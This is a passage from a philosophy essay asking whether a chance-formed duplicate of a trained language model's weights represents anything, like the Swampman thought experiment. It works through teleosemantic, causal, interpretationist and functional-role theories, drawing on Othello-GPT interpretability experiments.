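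Success is harder to assess, because something has to determine what the task is. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but the news hardly spreads, so most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that nobody has retrained also answers "Warsaw". It fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. To decide which task it has, Williams asks which outcomes stabilised the model's dispositions in the past. By this test, pre-training gives a model the task of predicting text, and fine-tuning can add the task of answering truthfully.

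This reintroduces a history requirement. Nothing stabilised the duplicate's dispositions, so when it first arises it has no tasks, its correspondences explain no successes, and it represents neither capital cities nor word statistics. Williams takes his account of success from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled content.

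Experiments on the duplicate could not supply the tasks it lacks. Williams proposes changing a model's activations to fit either the real relation between countries and capitals or how often people pair the words, then seeing which change improves performance more. The two can differ for a country such as Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. The duplicate would produce the same outputs as the original in this experiment, but the experimenter would still have to choose a standard for scoring them. Williams notes that Harding (2023) is willing to stipulate a model's task. That would give the duplicate content immediately, but the content would depend on the experimenter's choice.

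### Success without a past

Other theories try to define success by present facts. *Success semantics*, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927, uses desires to do this. On this view, a belief is true when the actions it prompts would satisfy the person's desires, and a desire is satisfied by the outcome that typically results from it and ends it. Swampman meets these conditions. When he is thirsty, he goes to the tap, drinks and stops being thirsty, so the state that sends him to the tap is true if the tap has water.

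A language model that only answers questions has nothing that obviously corresponds to thirst. It stops writing when it produces a token that marks the end of the answer, whatever has happened in the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them, and finds the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. Success semantics applies more naturally to a model that edits a program, runs tests and continues until the tests pass. Passing the tests ends the activity, so we could say that a state that leads to an edit is true if the program has the fault that the edit repairs. A duplicate in the same set-up would have the same content as soon as it started work. A drawback of this theory is that a system without desires has no content, however much it seems to know.

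A related approach keeps the functions of teleosemantics but defines them by present or future contribution. Marshall Abrams proposed one version in 2005, and Nanay's *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2014) defends another. For Nanay, a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. To test whether a heart has the function of pumping blood, he considers imaginary situations, fairly close to the actual one, in which it pumps blood. The heart has that function if some situations in which pumping helps the organism are closer to reality than any in which it doesn't. The actual situation doesn't count, so a heart that has stopped still has the function. Nanay points out that Swampman's heart has it too, despite having no history.

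Nanay's main reason for the definition is a circularity he finds in historical theories, rather than Swampman. He had already made this argument in *A Modal Theory of Function* (2010). On a historical theory, a heart has the function for which selection favoured earlier hearts. The theory must therefore identify which earlier things were hearts, and the most plausible way is to ask which of them had the function of pumping blood. The objection has less force against the historical account of Othello-GPT, because researchers can identify the pattern for "mine" by its activations without mentioning any function.

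Nanay combines his definition with teleosemantics, so that a state represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to fitness. He applies this only to states that directly guide action, such as those that represent a cup's position, size and weight when someone reaches for it, and not to beliefs or other thoughts. Even these states can guide actions that succeed but are harmful. For example, a person who catches a hand grenade has represented its position correctly and dies as a result. Nanay replies that the same information would have helped the person to duck, and that such nearby possibilities determine what the state represents.

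A text-only model doesn't reach for anything and has no offspring, so Nanay's theory doesn't apply to it as written. We could extend the theory by replacing fitness with being kept and copied. If the Othello duplicate carried information about the board, it would make legal moves, and people who wanted legal moves would keep it. But its owner might instead keep it as a curiosity because its weights arose by chance, whatever moves it made. Nanay accepts that which situations count as close depends on what somebody is trying to explain, so the duplicate's functions could vary with the explanation. Artiga objects more generally, in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, that the property Nanay defines isn't the one scientists normally attribute when they say that something has a function. Papineau objects on different grounds, arguing that history is what unifies representation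 as a natural kind.

### Zebras and painted mules

*Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) describes Jerry Fodor's approach as one on which content consists only of causal or lawlike relations to the world. The theory relies on neither success nor functions. It has to leave room for error, since a person's concept of a zebra sometimes responds to cleverly painted mules as well as to zebras.

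*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains Fodor's solution, *asymmetric dependence*, using mules painted to look like zebras. Painted mules trigger the concept *zebra* only because zebras do, and the reverse isn't true. If zebras stopped triggering it, painted mules would stop too. A more careful observer could learn to ignore painted mules and still recognise zebras. The concept is therefore about zebras, and applying it to a mule is a mistake.

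These conditions concern what would happen, so something that came into existence a second ago can meet them. Suppose we connect a camera to a chance duplicate of a model that can process images. Its pattern for zebras would respond to zebras and painted mules exactly as the original's would. If the theory implies that the original has a concept of zebras, it also implies that the duplicate has one and can misapply it.

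For a text-only model, the dependence seems to be the reverse of what the theory requires. The model's pattern responds to the word "zebra", and zebras affect it only by leading people to type that word. If people started calling zebras something else, the word would still trigger the pattern but the animals no longer would. The connection to zebras depends on the connection to the word, so the pattern seems to be about the word. For the trained original, one could reply that the word triggers this pattern only because people used it for zebras when they wrote the training text. This reply doesn't work for the duplicate, because it has no training history.

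### Making sense of the duplicate

According to *interpretationism*, a system believes and wants whatever the best overall interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. An interpreter would make sense of the duplicate and the original in the same way, and that interpretation would predict the duplicate's answers just as well after the interpreter learned that the duplicate's weights arose by accident. One objection to a version that considers only behaviour is that it also ascribes beliefs to Blockhead, which only looks up stored replies. Functional-role theories can avoid this because they require internal states to interact in ways that Blockhead's don't.

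In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski tries to combine this kind of view with teleosemantics. He thinks that something means what it has been optimised to reflect, and he distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically optimised* if some past process, such as natural selection or training, optimised it. It is *structurally optimised* if assuming that it is optimised predicts its features well, whatever produced it. A chess grandmaster's moves, for example, are easy to explain by the desire to win, and Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised to fit the world in the same way. The chance duplicate is structurally optimised too, because anyone who assumed that training had fitted its weights to human text would predict its outputs very well.

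James Diacoumis, whose comment on an earlier post prompted Demski's essay, objects that Swampman's thoughts haven't gone through any optimisation. He grants that it may be useful to describe them *as if* they had, but argues that history then no longer constitutes their content, so the theory is no longer teleosemantics. Demski concedes that philosophers have probably used the term this way, but thinks his version still keeps the insight he cares about.

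### "1+1=2" in a cloud of gas

Demski also describes a drawback of structural optimisation. The atoms in the universe's gas pass through so many arrangements that somewhere, at some moment, they will spell out "1+1=2". If looking optimised is enough for meaning, this accidental arrangement means that one plus one equals two.

One could reply that the inscription doesn't really look optimised, because random motion explains gas in general much better than the hypothesis that gas writes messages. Demski doubts that this works, because he thinks we need to be able to consider things individually, and the message hypothesis explains this patch of gas at this moment very well. He admits in a footnote that he isn't sure, since context may matter. He therefore lets people choose between the two kinds of optimisation, requiring history if they want the inscription to be meaningless or only structure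 if they want Swampman's thoughts to have meaning.

Diacoumis thinks a theory can have both results. He suggests that producers and consumers, such as a frog's visual system and the motor system that snaps its tongue, give a state content through their present causal roles, even if no past process optimised them. Swampman has a full set of such mechanisms, organised as they are in other people. No sophisticated mechanism produces the gas's inscription. A reader could supply a meaning, but the inscription itself would be an "empty vehicle".

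This distinction groups the duplicate with Swampman, at least while it is running. Given "1+1=", it produces "2" because its later layers use patterns that its earlier layers produced. It also produces "3" when given "1+2=", so one accident yields a very large number of correct answers, whereas the gas spells one equation and then disperses. This also weakens Demski's case for treating the inscription as optimised, because a good hypothesis should predict something beyond the symbols that suggested it, and the message hypothesis predicts nothing more about the gas. If nobody ever loads the duplicate's file, no layer produces or uses patterns, and the file is more like the inscription.

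Diacoumis acknowledges that his view has problems. It moves towards internalism, on which content depends only on what is inside a system, and many philosophers reject this. It is also unclear which consumer fixes the content when several could use the same state. Suppose that some of Othello-GPT's later layers use the pattern for "mine" to predict the next move, while others use it to predict when the game will end. If training preserved the pattern because of only one of these uses, then on a historical theory that use could fix the content, but the duplicate has no training history.

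Lies create a further difficulty for Demski. Someone who falsely says that the sun is green has not optimised the sentence to fit the facts, yet it clearly means that the sun is green. Demski answers that society keeps words meaningful through norms against lying and misuse. For example, people will correct someone who calls a hose a "wire". So even his theory relies, for words, on a process outside the individual speaker, and that process had no part in producing the duplicate's weights.

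### A name and a kind word

Names show how much a model's present structure can determine without a training history. Suppose the only information about Pythagoras in the original's training text is that he proved the theorem about right-angled triangles, but an unknown Babylonian actually proved it. On Kripke's account, as Koch applies it, the original's word "Pythagoras" refers to Pythagoras, so the sentence "Pythagoras proved the theorem" is false when the original produces it. The duplicate has no causal chain of reference leading back to him. On a functional-role theory, its name can refer only to whoever fits the information, namely the Babylonian, so the same sentence is true when the duplicate produces it.

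Søgaard favours a mixed theory. He thinks internal models naturally fix the meanings of colour words, while chains of communication are better suited to names. On this theory, the duplicate could keep the meaning of "red" but lose the reference of "Einstein".

This result is awkward for Søgaard. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues against the view that only fine-tuned chatbots can refer to things by saying it would be absurd if only one of two models with identical parameters understood language. But his own theory, like any that gives outside causes a role, allows identical models to differ in at least some of their contents.

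The word "water" presents a different problem because, in the Twin Earth case, the same weights suit both planets, so the duplicate's present structure fits water and twater equally well. The model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't distinguish the two liquids, because the textbooks on both planets contain the formula "H2O", although it describes a different substance on each. The present structure can fix a general description, such as *the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers*, but both liquids satisfy it.

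| Theory | "Pythagoras" in the duplicate | "Water" in the duplicate, running on Earth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional role, internal only | Whoever fits the information | Any liquid that fits the description | Leaves reference open |
| Structural correspondence alone | Anyone in a matching position | Both liquids | Gives almost everything content |
| Exploited correspondence, as in Williams | Nobody at first | Nothing at first | Past training determines success |
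| Success semantics | Nobody, unless the model has desires that concern him | Water, if the model has desires that only water satisfies | Requires desires |
| Nanay's functions | Outside the theory's scope | Outside it for a text-only model | Requires fitness and varies with the explanation |
| Asymmetric dependence | Apparently the word itself | Apparently the word itself; with a camera, perhaps both liquids | Gets stuck at words for text-only models |
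| Interpretationism | Whoever makes best sense of the answers | Water, since that is what users ask about | Content depends on the surroundings |

The theories that let the duplicate's "water" refer to water do so because the duplicate is running on Earth. If somebody carried the disk to the twin planet and people there used the model, an interpreter would take "water" to refer to twater. On a historical theory, if the trained original were moved there, its "water" would still refer to water at first, because its training text came from Earth.

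*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* considers a more extreme case, in which Swampman appears on a planet whose inhabitants speak a language with a different syntax, don't look like humans or have no culture at all. People who want to attribute content to him would have trouble deciding which, because a lot of content depends on society. The paper still maintains that he would have some content, either immediately or very soon.

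The duplicate has a stronger claim to reference in mathematics. In arithmetic, the number two may be nothing more than its place among the other numbers. If so, the way the duplicate uses "2" could be enough to make the numeral refer to that number, regardless of the duplicate's history or surroundings. The duplicate's "1+1=2" would then be true, even if its sentences about water were not about one particular liquid.

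*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an experiment that suggests directions are harder. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids filled with 0s and a single 1, and asked it for the direction of the 1. After seeing examples that included only northerly or easterly directions, GPT-3 could also identify south and west. It also adapted quickly to rotated grids, where the words no longer matched the usual directions. The relations GPT-3 had learned fitted either arrangement, and the examples in the prompt determined which one it used. A chance duplicate of GPT-3 would give the same answers. Its weights would determine that north is the opposite of south, but not which way north is.

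## Is it tolerable to say that the duplicate represents nothing?

The trained original and the chance duplicate both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. On many historical theories, only the original's states or words can be about Paris. Philosophers have long argued over whether the corresponding claim about Swampman is believable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a conference paper with almost the same title as Demski's essay, mentions an informal survey of colleagues who want an account of the mind that fits natural science, in which Swampman was the main thing that kept them from accepting teleosemantics.

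Most defenders of teleosemantics agree that Swampman represents nothing and try to show that this is only a minor problem for their theory. The arguments on both sides concern people and animals, so applying them to language models is an inference.

### An intuition and an argument about causes

The intuition is that an exact duplicate must think what the original thinks, but hardly anyone applies it to every thought. David Papineau grants that an accidental duplicate of himself might be unable to think about his wife or Nelson's Column, because it has never had contact with them. But he admits it seems odd to deny that the duplicate could represent the wetness of the water it is standing in.

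The duplicate processes its prompt directly but has no such contact with Paris. Suppose one of its activation patterns occurs whenever a quotation in the prompt is still open, and makes a closing quotation mark more likely. It seems odd to deny that this pattern represents the open quotation, but a historical theory of representation has to deny it because the duplicate was never trained. The intuition that the duplicate represents something is therefore stronger for states about text than for states about cities.

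The argument about causes is part of methodological individualism, a position Jerry Fodor defended, and doesn't depend on intuitions. Science explains events by their causes, so it should group things by their causal powers, or what they can bring about. When Swampman appears, his states have the same causal powers as Davidson's, so they should belong to the same scientific kinds. If states with a given content form a scientific kind, his states should also have the same contents as Davidson's. The premise about causal powers is even easier to accept for models, because given the same prompt, a pattern in the duplicate changes next-token probabilities exactly as it does in the original.

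The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this argument would force biologists to change how they classify things. A classification by present causal powers would count Swampman's kidneys as kidneys, but not those of people on dialysis, which cannot do what healthy kidneys do. Biologists also rely on descent when they group animals into species or call one animal the offspring of another. Similarly, if a download error damages a weights file, people who work with models call the result a corrupted copy of the model, even if it now produces gibberish.

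These examples show that there are legitimate ways to classify things other than by their causal powers. They don't show that content depends on descent in the way that being a corrupted copy does. According to the encyclopedia, the dispute depends on whether states need a history to be true or false in the ordinary sense, and whether cognitive science needs such states.

### A fuel gauge, a hat and a Swampwoman

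One way to defend teleosemantics is to weaken the intuition against it. Karen Neander suggested in 1991 that people are misled by a habit that is reliable in nature. Nothing as intricate as an eye arises there without selection, so we see intricate organisation and assume that the parts have functions. We also assume this in imaginary cases where it is false. People form the same habit with fluent chatbots, because the ones they use all came from training.

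Fred Dretske's example is Twin-Tercel, a car that comes together by accident when a storm hits a junkyard. It is a molecule-for-molecule replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move as the fuel runs down. Dretske argues that we shouldn't call the gauge broken, though we might want to, because a broken thing has failed to do what it was designed to do, and nobody designed this one to do anything. He suggests that if we should correct our first reaction to the car, perhaps we should also correct our first reaction to Swampman.

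The example also works for weights. Suppose a weight file matches the trained model's file except for a long block of zeros, and the model loaded from it produces nonsense whenever a prompt mentions chess. The zeros are damage if the file came from a faulty download, but if the whole file arose by chance, they are no more a fault than any other part of it. Someone can accept this about functions and still insist that Swampman thinks. In his case, the idea that he is conscious supports that view.

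*Teleosemantics and Swampman* starts from the point that most people agree Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, whom he has never met. It then uses a theory of the brain called SINBAD to argue that all his concepts are in the same position. The paper illustrates the theory with an imaginary machine that makes a mould of a hat, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. The small plastic hat represents that particular hat because the hat was its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. According to SINBAD, the cortex builds models in a similar way from regularities in the world, such as the properties that cats share, and each group of cells represents the regularity that shaped it. No regularity shaped Swampman's cells, so on this theory they don't represent anything.

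The paper acknowledges that this argument fails if SINBAD is wrong about the cortex. There is much less doubt about how language models learn, because developers write the training program. Regularities in the text shaped the trained original's weights but not the duplicate's. However, the claim that whatever shaped a pattern determines what it represents is still a philosophical one, not a finding about training.

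To make the verdict easier to accept, the paper gives Swampman a substitute for content, which it calls "pragmatic" content. His internal structures happen to fit the world, and he applies them to particular things, so an observer can treat one of these structures as being about Davidson's house and use this to explain why Swampman walks up to the door. The paper also allows that Swampman has beliefs and desires, in the sense of states with the right causal roles, although these states are neither true nor false. On this view, we could still say that the duplicate model "thinks" Paris is the capital of France, as a convenient way to predict its answers.

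Pragmatic content is indeterminate when a structure fits two things equally well. If Davidson mistakes an elm for a beech, his history can determine that his thought was about beeches and was false. Nothing determines this for Swampman. The paper adds the case of Swampwoman, who forms by chance and looks strikingly like Ruth Millikan, but whose brain fits the world badly. Few people would say that Swampwoman has many false beliefs about cats and water, but people would be much more inclined to say this of Millikan if an accident scrambled her brain into the same state.

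Imagine a similar pair of models, two identical files that give fluent but mostly wrong answers about medicines. One was trained on web pages full of errors, and we would naturally say that it picked up false information. The other arose by chance, and we are less tempted to say that it is mistaken about medicines than that it produces strings that would mislead a reader. It is easy to credit the duplicate with knowledge when all its answers are right, but a file full of errors removes that temptation. This case seems to weaken the intuition more than Twin-Tercel does, because it concerns content directly.

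### Water, cows and half a file

Other replies don't dispute the intuition but argue that it is irrelevant. In a 2001 article, Papineau presents teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, comparable to the discovery that water is H2O. People recognise water by how it looks and tastes and where it flows, and chemists discovered what it is. Putnam's twater has the same surface features but a different composition, so it isn't water, even if everyone who saw it would call it that. Similarly, people recognise representation by how creatures behave, and teleosemanticists claim that a history of selection underlies it. Swampman has the surface features without the history, so Papineau concludes that he is "not even the start of an objection".

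The comparison separates what we cannot rule out from what is possible. In 1700 nobody could rule out that water was something other than H2O, but since water is H2O, it could never have been anything else. Similarly, a person may be unable to rule out that Swampman has thoughts, even though he cannot have any. This holds only if teleosemantics is true, so the comparison is not evidence for the theory and shows only that the intuition that he does have thoughts doesn't refute it.

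Neander and Millikan replied along these lines in 1996, in the same issue of the journal *Mind and Language* as Dretske's car example. Neander imagined a swampcow, an accidental replica of a cow. If a species is a group of animals related by descent, the swampcow isn't a cow, however closely it resembles one.

Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) defends a general view of kinds that explains why origins matter. A real kind lets us infer many things about some members from what we know about others. These inferences succeed because something makes the members alike, and that something is the essence of the kind. People are alike because they share a history, but Swampman is like them because the thought experiment stipulates it.

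Weights files illustrate this view. Suppose someone finds that the first half of a file matches the first half of the trained original's file. If the file is a copy, copying explains the match, so the second half will almost certainly match too. If the file consists of random bits, the match is no evidence that the second half will match.

This reasoning has a limit with files, because someone can compare two of them in full. If they match, everything known about the original's answers applies to the duplicate, even though the match is an accident. Kinds are useful for inferring what nobody has checked, so they add nothing after a full comparison. Millikan can reply that we still can't infer anything about a third file from the duplicate.

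In *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*, Millikan (2010) argues that armchair reflection cannot settle the meanings of basic empirical terms, because speakers don't pass on shared criteria along with the words. If "represents" is such a term, a strong feeling that it applies to the duplicate is not good evidence that it does. The same goes for a strong feeling that a file of random bits represents nothing.

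### What if Swampmen were common?

The water comparison works only because swampcreatures are imaginary. Peters (2014) points out in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that Papineau conceded that actual cases would threaten his theory. A few exceptions might not matter. Heavy water, for example, contains molecules of HDO, and chemists could refuse to count it as water if this made their theory simpler. But if many actual creatures had no history of selection and still behaved like representers, the proposed reduction would be false.

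In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski is mostly content to accept that Swampman's thoughts don't refer to anything if reference requires a history of optimisation. The Swampman case depends on a "thermodynamic miracle", and he doesn't think it matters for AI safety. A chance duplicate of a large model would also be such a miracle, though whether smaller networks can work without training is a separate question.

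David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued in 1997 that teleosemanticists are not entitled to the comparison with water. In his 2001 reply, Papineau stayed neutral on whether "belief" picks out the same kind of state in every possible world, or whatever plays the role of belief in each world. On the second option, a world with a large population of Swampmen would contain believers, because states without a history would play the role there. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson answered in 2002 that the second option hardly differs from *functionalism*, on which a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief. The requirement of a history then looks optional.

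Papineau has since given up this neutrality. He now holds that "belief" and "representation" name kinds constituted by a history of selection, so Swampman would not represent anything in any world. Suppose that in some world, working language models regularly formed by accident and nobody ever trained one. The option Papineau once left open, if extended to these models, would allow their states to have content, but his later view rules this out. The later view avoids the collapse into functionalism, but it relies heavily on the claim that selection is what unifies representation.

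Kim argued in 2021 that Swampman should still worry teleosemanticists, and distinguished what underlies certain surface features in the actual world from what must underlie them. Even if selection has shaped every creature that has ever represented anything, something else could produce the same surface features in another possible world. To deny that the duplicate represents anything, teleosemanticists have to show that selection is part of what representation is, and not just how it has come about so far.

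### Does history explain anything in the present?

Peter Schulte made a similar point in 2020. People discovered that water covers 71% of the Earth's surface, but nobody thinks that this is the nature of water. Schulte argued that being H2O is different because it explains how water behaves, such as when it boils. If a history of selection is the nature of representation, it should likewise explain the features by which we recognise representation. Those features are present dispositions, such as snapping at a fly, and the present structure of the brain explains them. Swampman has the same structure and dispositions without the history.

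The objection is particularly clear for language models. The weights, the prompt and the program that runs them determine every probability the model computes. Someone who knows all three can work out those probabilities without knowing whether the weights came from training.

Papineau replied that Schulte was asking the wrong question. He agrees that an animal's own structure may explain why it has certain features, but thinks we must also explain why the features of a natural kind keep occurring together in different things. His example is animals that catch insects in the air, such as swallows, bats and dragonflies, which have sharp senses, large beaks or mouths and the ability to swoop. Each animal's body explains how it hunts, while similar selection pressures explain why these features occur together in animals that evolved separately. Papineau thinks the essence of a kind is whatever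 explains why its features cluster, and that for both these hunters and representation, the explanation is past selection.

This reply also works for models, though only to a limited extent. Weights explain each model's answers, but not why so many separately trained networks end up with similar internal patterns. Training on similar tasks explains that similarity, even if one file has the same patterns by chance.

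It is less clear that whatever explains why features occur together is part of what those features are. Watchmaking explains why springs, cogs and hands occur together in so many objects. If a watch formed by accident, we might argue about whether to call it a watch, but it could still keep time. Papineau's argument would exclude the duplicate from representing anything if representing is like being a watch, but not if it is like keeping time.

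Schulte had suggested that teleosemanticists could also argue that our ordinary idea of representation includes a standard that false judgements fail to meet, and that selection explains this standard. Papineau doesn't think this helps. Evolution may have shaped our knuckles for hitting, but this doesn't mean that we ought to hit people. Non-historical theories can also provide a weaker standard, more like a dress code, since they too distinguish true states from false ones. Selection does explain what a trait is designed to do, but opponents of historical theories deny that our ordinary idea of representation includes design. People often do have design in mind when they talk about chatbots, and say that a model is "supposed to" give accurate answers. They would say the same about the duplicate until they learned where it came from.

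### Papineau's five features

Papineau lists five features that occur together in animals that have representations, and says an animal with one can be expected to have the others. Language models provide a test because they have no evolutionary history.

| Feature | Example in animals | Trained language model | Chance duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part produces states that match outside conditions, and another responds suitably | A frog's visual system and its tongue | Earlier and later layers of Othello-GPT, if predicting a move counts as a response | Same |
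| A range of related states for a range of related conditions | Different states for insects in different places | Patterns for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square | Same |
| Many different stimuli can produce the same state | A monkey recognises a leopard from various angles or when part of it is hidden | The same pattern for a square after many different transcripts | Same |
| Intermediate states help to produce later ones | Edges and distances, then three-dimensional shapes | Layers that build on earlier layers | Same |
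| Conditioning refines the system | An animal learns new signs of danger | Training, which normally stops before use | None yet |

The first feature is the hardest to judge. The conditions that matter to a frog are in the world, whereas a text-only model deals with the world only through text. Othello-GPT has the feature if its patterns are about the board and not just sequences of moves. The evidence for the second and third features is better, since Li's probes could identify the contents of squares across many games. The fourth is clearest in networks that classify images. Landau and Keren describe how early layers in these networks can come to detect edges while later layers respond to parts of objects.

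The fifth feature applies to a model during training, which works somewhat like conditioning with people's ratings of answers in place of rewards, but not during use. When GPT-3 adjusted to rotated grids, for example, its weights stayed the same. The duplicate can also adapt to a prompt without changing its weights, and a developer could train it further, but no conditioning has shaped it so far.

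A trained model therefore has most, perhaps all, of the features in Papineau's cluster. It is less clear whether its training counts as the selection he means. He says that natural selection has shaped representational systems to help animals fit their behaviour to their circumstances. Taken literally, this excludes every language model. Elsewhere he also accepts functions that come from culture or from selection among connections in a developing brain. Training resembles this selection in the brain because it takes place within an individual, though it doesn't select among competitors.

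If training doesn't count, language models are the sort of common, actual case that Papineau said would threaten his theory. They share much of the cluster with animals, so natural selection doesn't explain every occurrence of it. His best response is to let training count. The essence of representation would then be a history of pressure towards suitable responses, whether in evolution or in training.

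A history of pressure towards suitable responses can explain what Othello-GPT has in common with a frog. One could object that models resemble each other because developers reuse the same designs and texts, much as copies of *Moby Dick* share the words of one original. Copying may explain what two chatbots have in common, but it can't explain the resemblance between Othello-GPT and a frog.

The broader definition also copes better with recent things that people care about but that played no part in the evolution of the species, such as iPads. *Making AI Intelligible* points out that evolutionary theories have trouble with these, whereas a language model's training text can include plenty about iPads. The broader definition still excludes the chance duplicate, which has four of the five features but got them by accident.

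### The first creature with a new state

Peters tries to avoid imaginary creatures. In his story, a random mutation gives a primitive animal a new inner state. The state occurs when a certain kind of thing is nearby, and makes the animal react in a way that helps it survive. The animal's offspring inherit the state and react the same way. According to teleosemantics, the offspring's state can represent that kind of thing because selection has favoured it for one generation, but the first animal's state represents nothing because it has no such history.

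The first animal is therefore a real creature in Swampman's position. If representation evolved, there must have been a first creature with each type of representation, so cases like this have been common. Peters anticipates the objection that traits evolve gradually, and replies that the argument only needs some first representational state, however slightly it differed from what came before.

He also mentions a difficulty Graham Macdonald raised in 1989. If the first animal's state represented nothing, then it can't have helped the animal survive by representing something. Selection would have favoured a state that represented nothing, and it is unclear how that could turn the state into a representation.

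Teleosemanticists can accept the verdict about the first animal. They already accept that a new organ has no function until selection has favoured it for some effect, and they can say the state gains content in the same way. But they can no longer dismiss the case as fiction, so Peters's argument succeeds against that particular reply.

Mutations are random, but training pushes weights towards lower loss, so even a newly formed pattern in the trained original exists partly because of the effect it was likely to have. The duplicate's patterns are like the mutant's new state in that they are useful, but their usefulness played no part in how they arose. Anyone persuaded by Peters that the mutant's state represents something has a reason to say the same about the duplicate's patterns.

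### Consciousness

Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, and if Davidson is conscious, Swampman is too. If Swampman has a sensation of red, then something seems red to him, and this seeming apparently has content. The view that he has experiences but no content therefore seems hard to defend.

The encyclopedia describes three possible positions. Dretske held that experience depends on content, so Swampman has neither. A teleosemanticist could instead say that Swampman has the sensation without its seeming to him that anything is red. Or something might seem red to him, but the seeming would be neither true nor false, which fits the old idea that people can't be wrong about how things seem to them. The verdict about Swampman is hardest to accept under the first position, which implies that he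 feels nothing when he burns his hand and screams.

Peters argues that Dretske's position also makes consciousness useless. Dretske and Michael Tye are *strong representationalists*, who identify an experience with content that meets some further conditions. For Tye, one condition is that the content is ready to affect beliefs and desires. If content also requires a history of selection, the first animal with the relevant state was unconscious, while its offspring were conscious even though they behaved in exactly the same way. Consciousness then seems to make no difference to behaviour. Peters finds this unacceptable, since surely the feeling of pain makes someone pull their hand off a hot plate.

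Tye proposed in 1998 that a creature without a history could gain content by doing well in its surroundings. Peters replies with an animal that always flees from a harmless slithery creature. Fleeing wastes energy, so on Tye's proposal the state that causes it has no content. If the slithery creatures then catch a disease that is deadly to the animal, fleeing becomes useful and the state gains content. The animal would become conscious because the health of other creatures had changed, even though its own behaviour had stayed the same.

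It is contested whether language models have any experiences, so this line of argument is much weaker for them. Someone who doubts that the trained original feels anything has no reason to think that the duplicate does. Someone who thinks that the original is conscious, and that consciousness depends only on present physical condition, has to accept that the duplicate is conscious too. If we ran the two files in turn on one machine, it would go through the same computational steps and produce the same output each time. A strong representationalist who thinks that representation requires a training history would have to say that running the original might involve experiences but running the duplicate could not. That would be as hard to accept as the verdict about Swampman, but the argument needs the additional premise that the original is conscious.

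Without that premise, little supports the idea that it must *seem* to the duplicate that something is so. That leaves the thought about the open quotation, which rests on what the pattern does in the network. Functional-role theories can explain that thought without mentioning experience.

### Do researchers check where weights came from?

Machine-learning researchers attribute representations to networks by inspecting them and intervening on them. The Othello experiments probed a network's activations and altered them, and no step depended on how the weights had arisen. *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, an extended abstract, makes the same observation about psychology and neuroscience, where researchers attribute representations without mentioning evolutionary history. It concludes that the concept of representation we want concerns how a system works now.

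Landau and Keren are more cautious about such evidence, since they don't think an encoding has content just because it is useful. They discuss the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models are converging on the same representations because they approximate the same reality. To compare two models, Huh's group checks whether pairs of inputs that are similar for one model are also similar for the other. This measures how closely the models' internal arrangements match, but it doesn't determine what either arrangement is about.

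The similarity measure would give the chance duplicate a perfect score against the original, so it cannot detect their different origins. Gröger and colleagues (2026), whose work Landau and Keren discuss, found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. After they corrected for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared, though some local similarity remained. Such a correction wouldn't expose the duplicate, because its match with the original, though accidental, holds for every input and would reappear each time the test was repeated.

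The extended abstract suggests defining a trait's function by what the trait is under pressure to do now, rather than by past selection, just as nearby charges determine an electric field whatever happened earlier. The environment determines which changes would improve an animal's chances, and the loss plays the same role for a network. The abstract describes training as a force that pushes the weights towards low loss and tends to keep them there.

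This proposal would help the duplicate only if something determined which loss applies to it. Any set of weights minimizes some loss. For example, the duplicate's weights *w*\* minimize the squared distance ‖*w* − *w*\*‖², which is zero when *w* = *w*\*. The loss for predicting human text is special for the original because a program used it to change the original's weights. No program applies a loss to the duplicate, but none applies one to the original after training either, so the proposal might also imply that an ordinary model in use lacks functions. Its defenders could reply that users and developers keep some models and discard others, but this selection is much less specific than a loss for each token.

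The philosopher Richmond makes a more careful argument from scientific practice. He agrees with Millikan that we can't treat Swampman as an example of a representing creature and learn what representation is by studying him. Instead, he uses Swampman to find out what scientific explanations depend on. Neuroscientists reason this way when an animal can still do a task after losing part of its brain, which suggests that it didn't need that part for the task. Similarly, researchers show frogs cardboard shapes to find out which features of prey they respond to, and nobody objects that the cardboard isn't a real insect.

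Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which one they have. Both laboratories use the same tests, brain scans and models to study their subject's memory, perception and ability to find his way around. Richmond sees no way in which the laboratory with Swampman would do worse. If explanations that mention representations work equally well without a history of selection, they don't depend on that history. And if the role of a scientific kind determines its nature, as teleosemanticists say, history is not part of the nature of representation.

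Richmond considers several replies. Something else might be making up for the missing history, as another part of the brain sometimes takes over after an injury, but he can't find anything that would do this. Teleosemanticists who accept short-term selection might say that Swampman has already learned a little by the time he reaches the laboratory. Richmond answers that Swampman could be sent there sooner. A defender might also say that science needs historical kinds to make general claims. Richmond replies that the defender should identify something that representational explanations are meant to achieve, and show that the laboratory with Swampman would fail to achieve it.

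The move to language models strengthens this objection more than any other. With Davidson and Swampman, we have to predict what two laboratories would find. But if one team received the original model's weights and another received the duplicate's, both would have exactly the same numbers, so the same tests would give the same results, even though the duplicate's file arose by chance.

One team could explain how the network came to have its board patterns by pointing to training on Othello transcripts, whereas the other would have to call it a coincidence. But Richmond's argument is about how a system's organisation supports its abilities, and he sets aside questions about how it acquired them.

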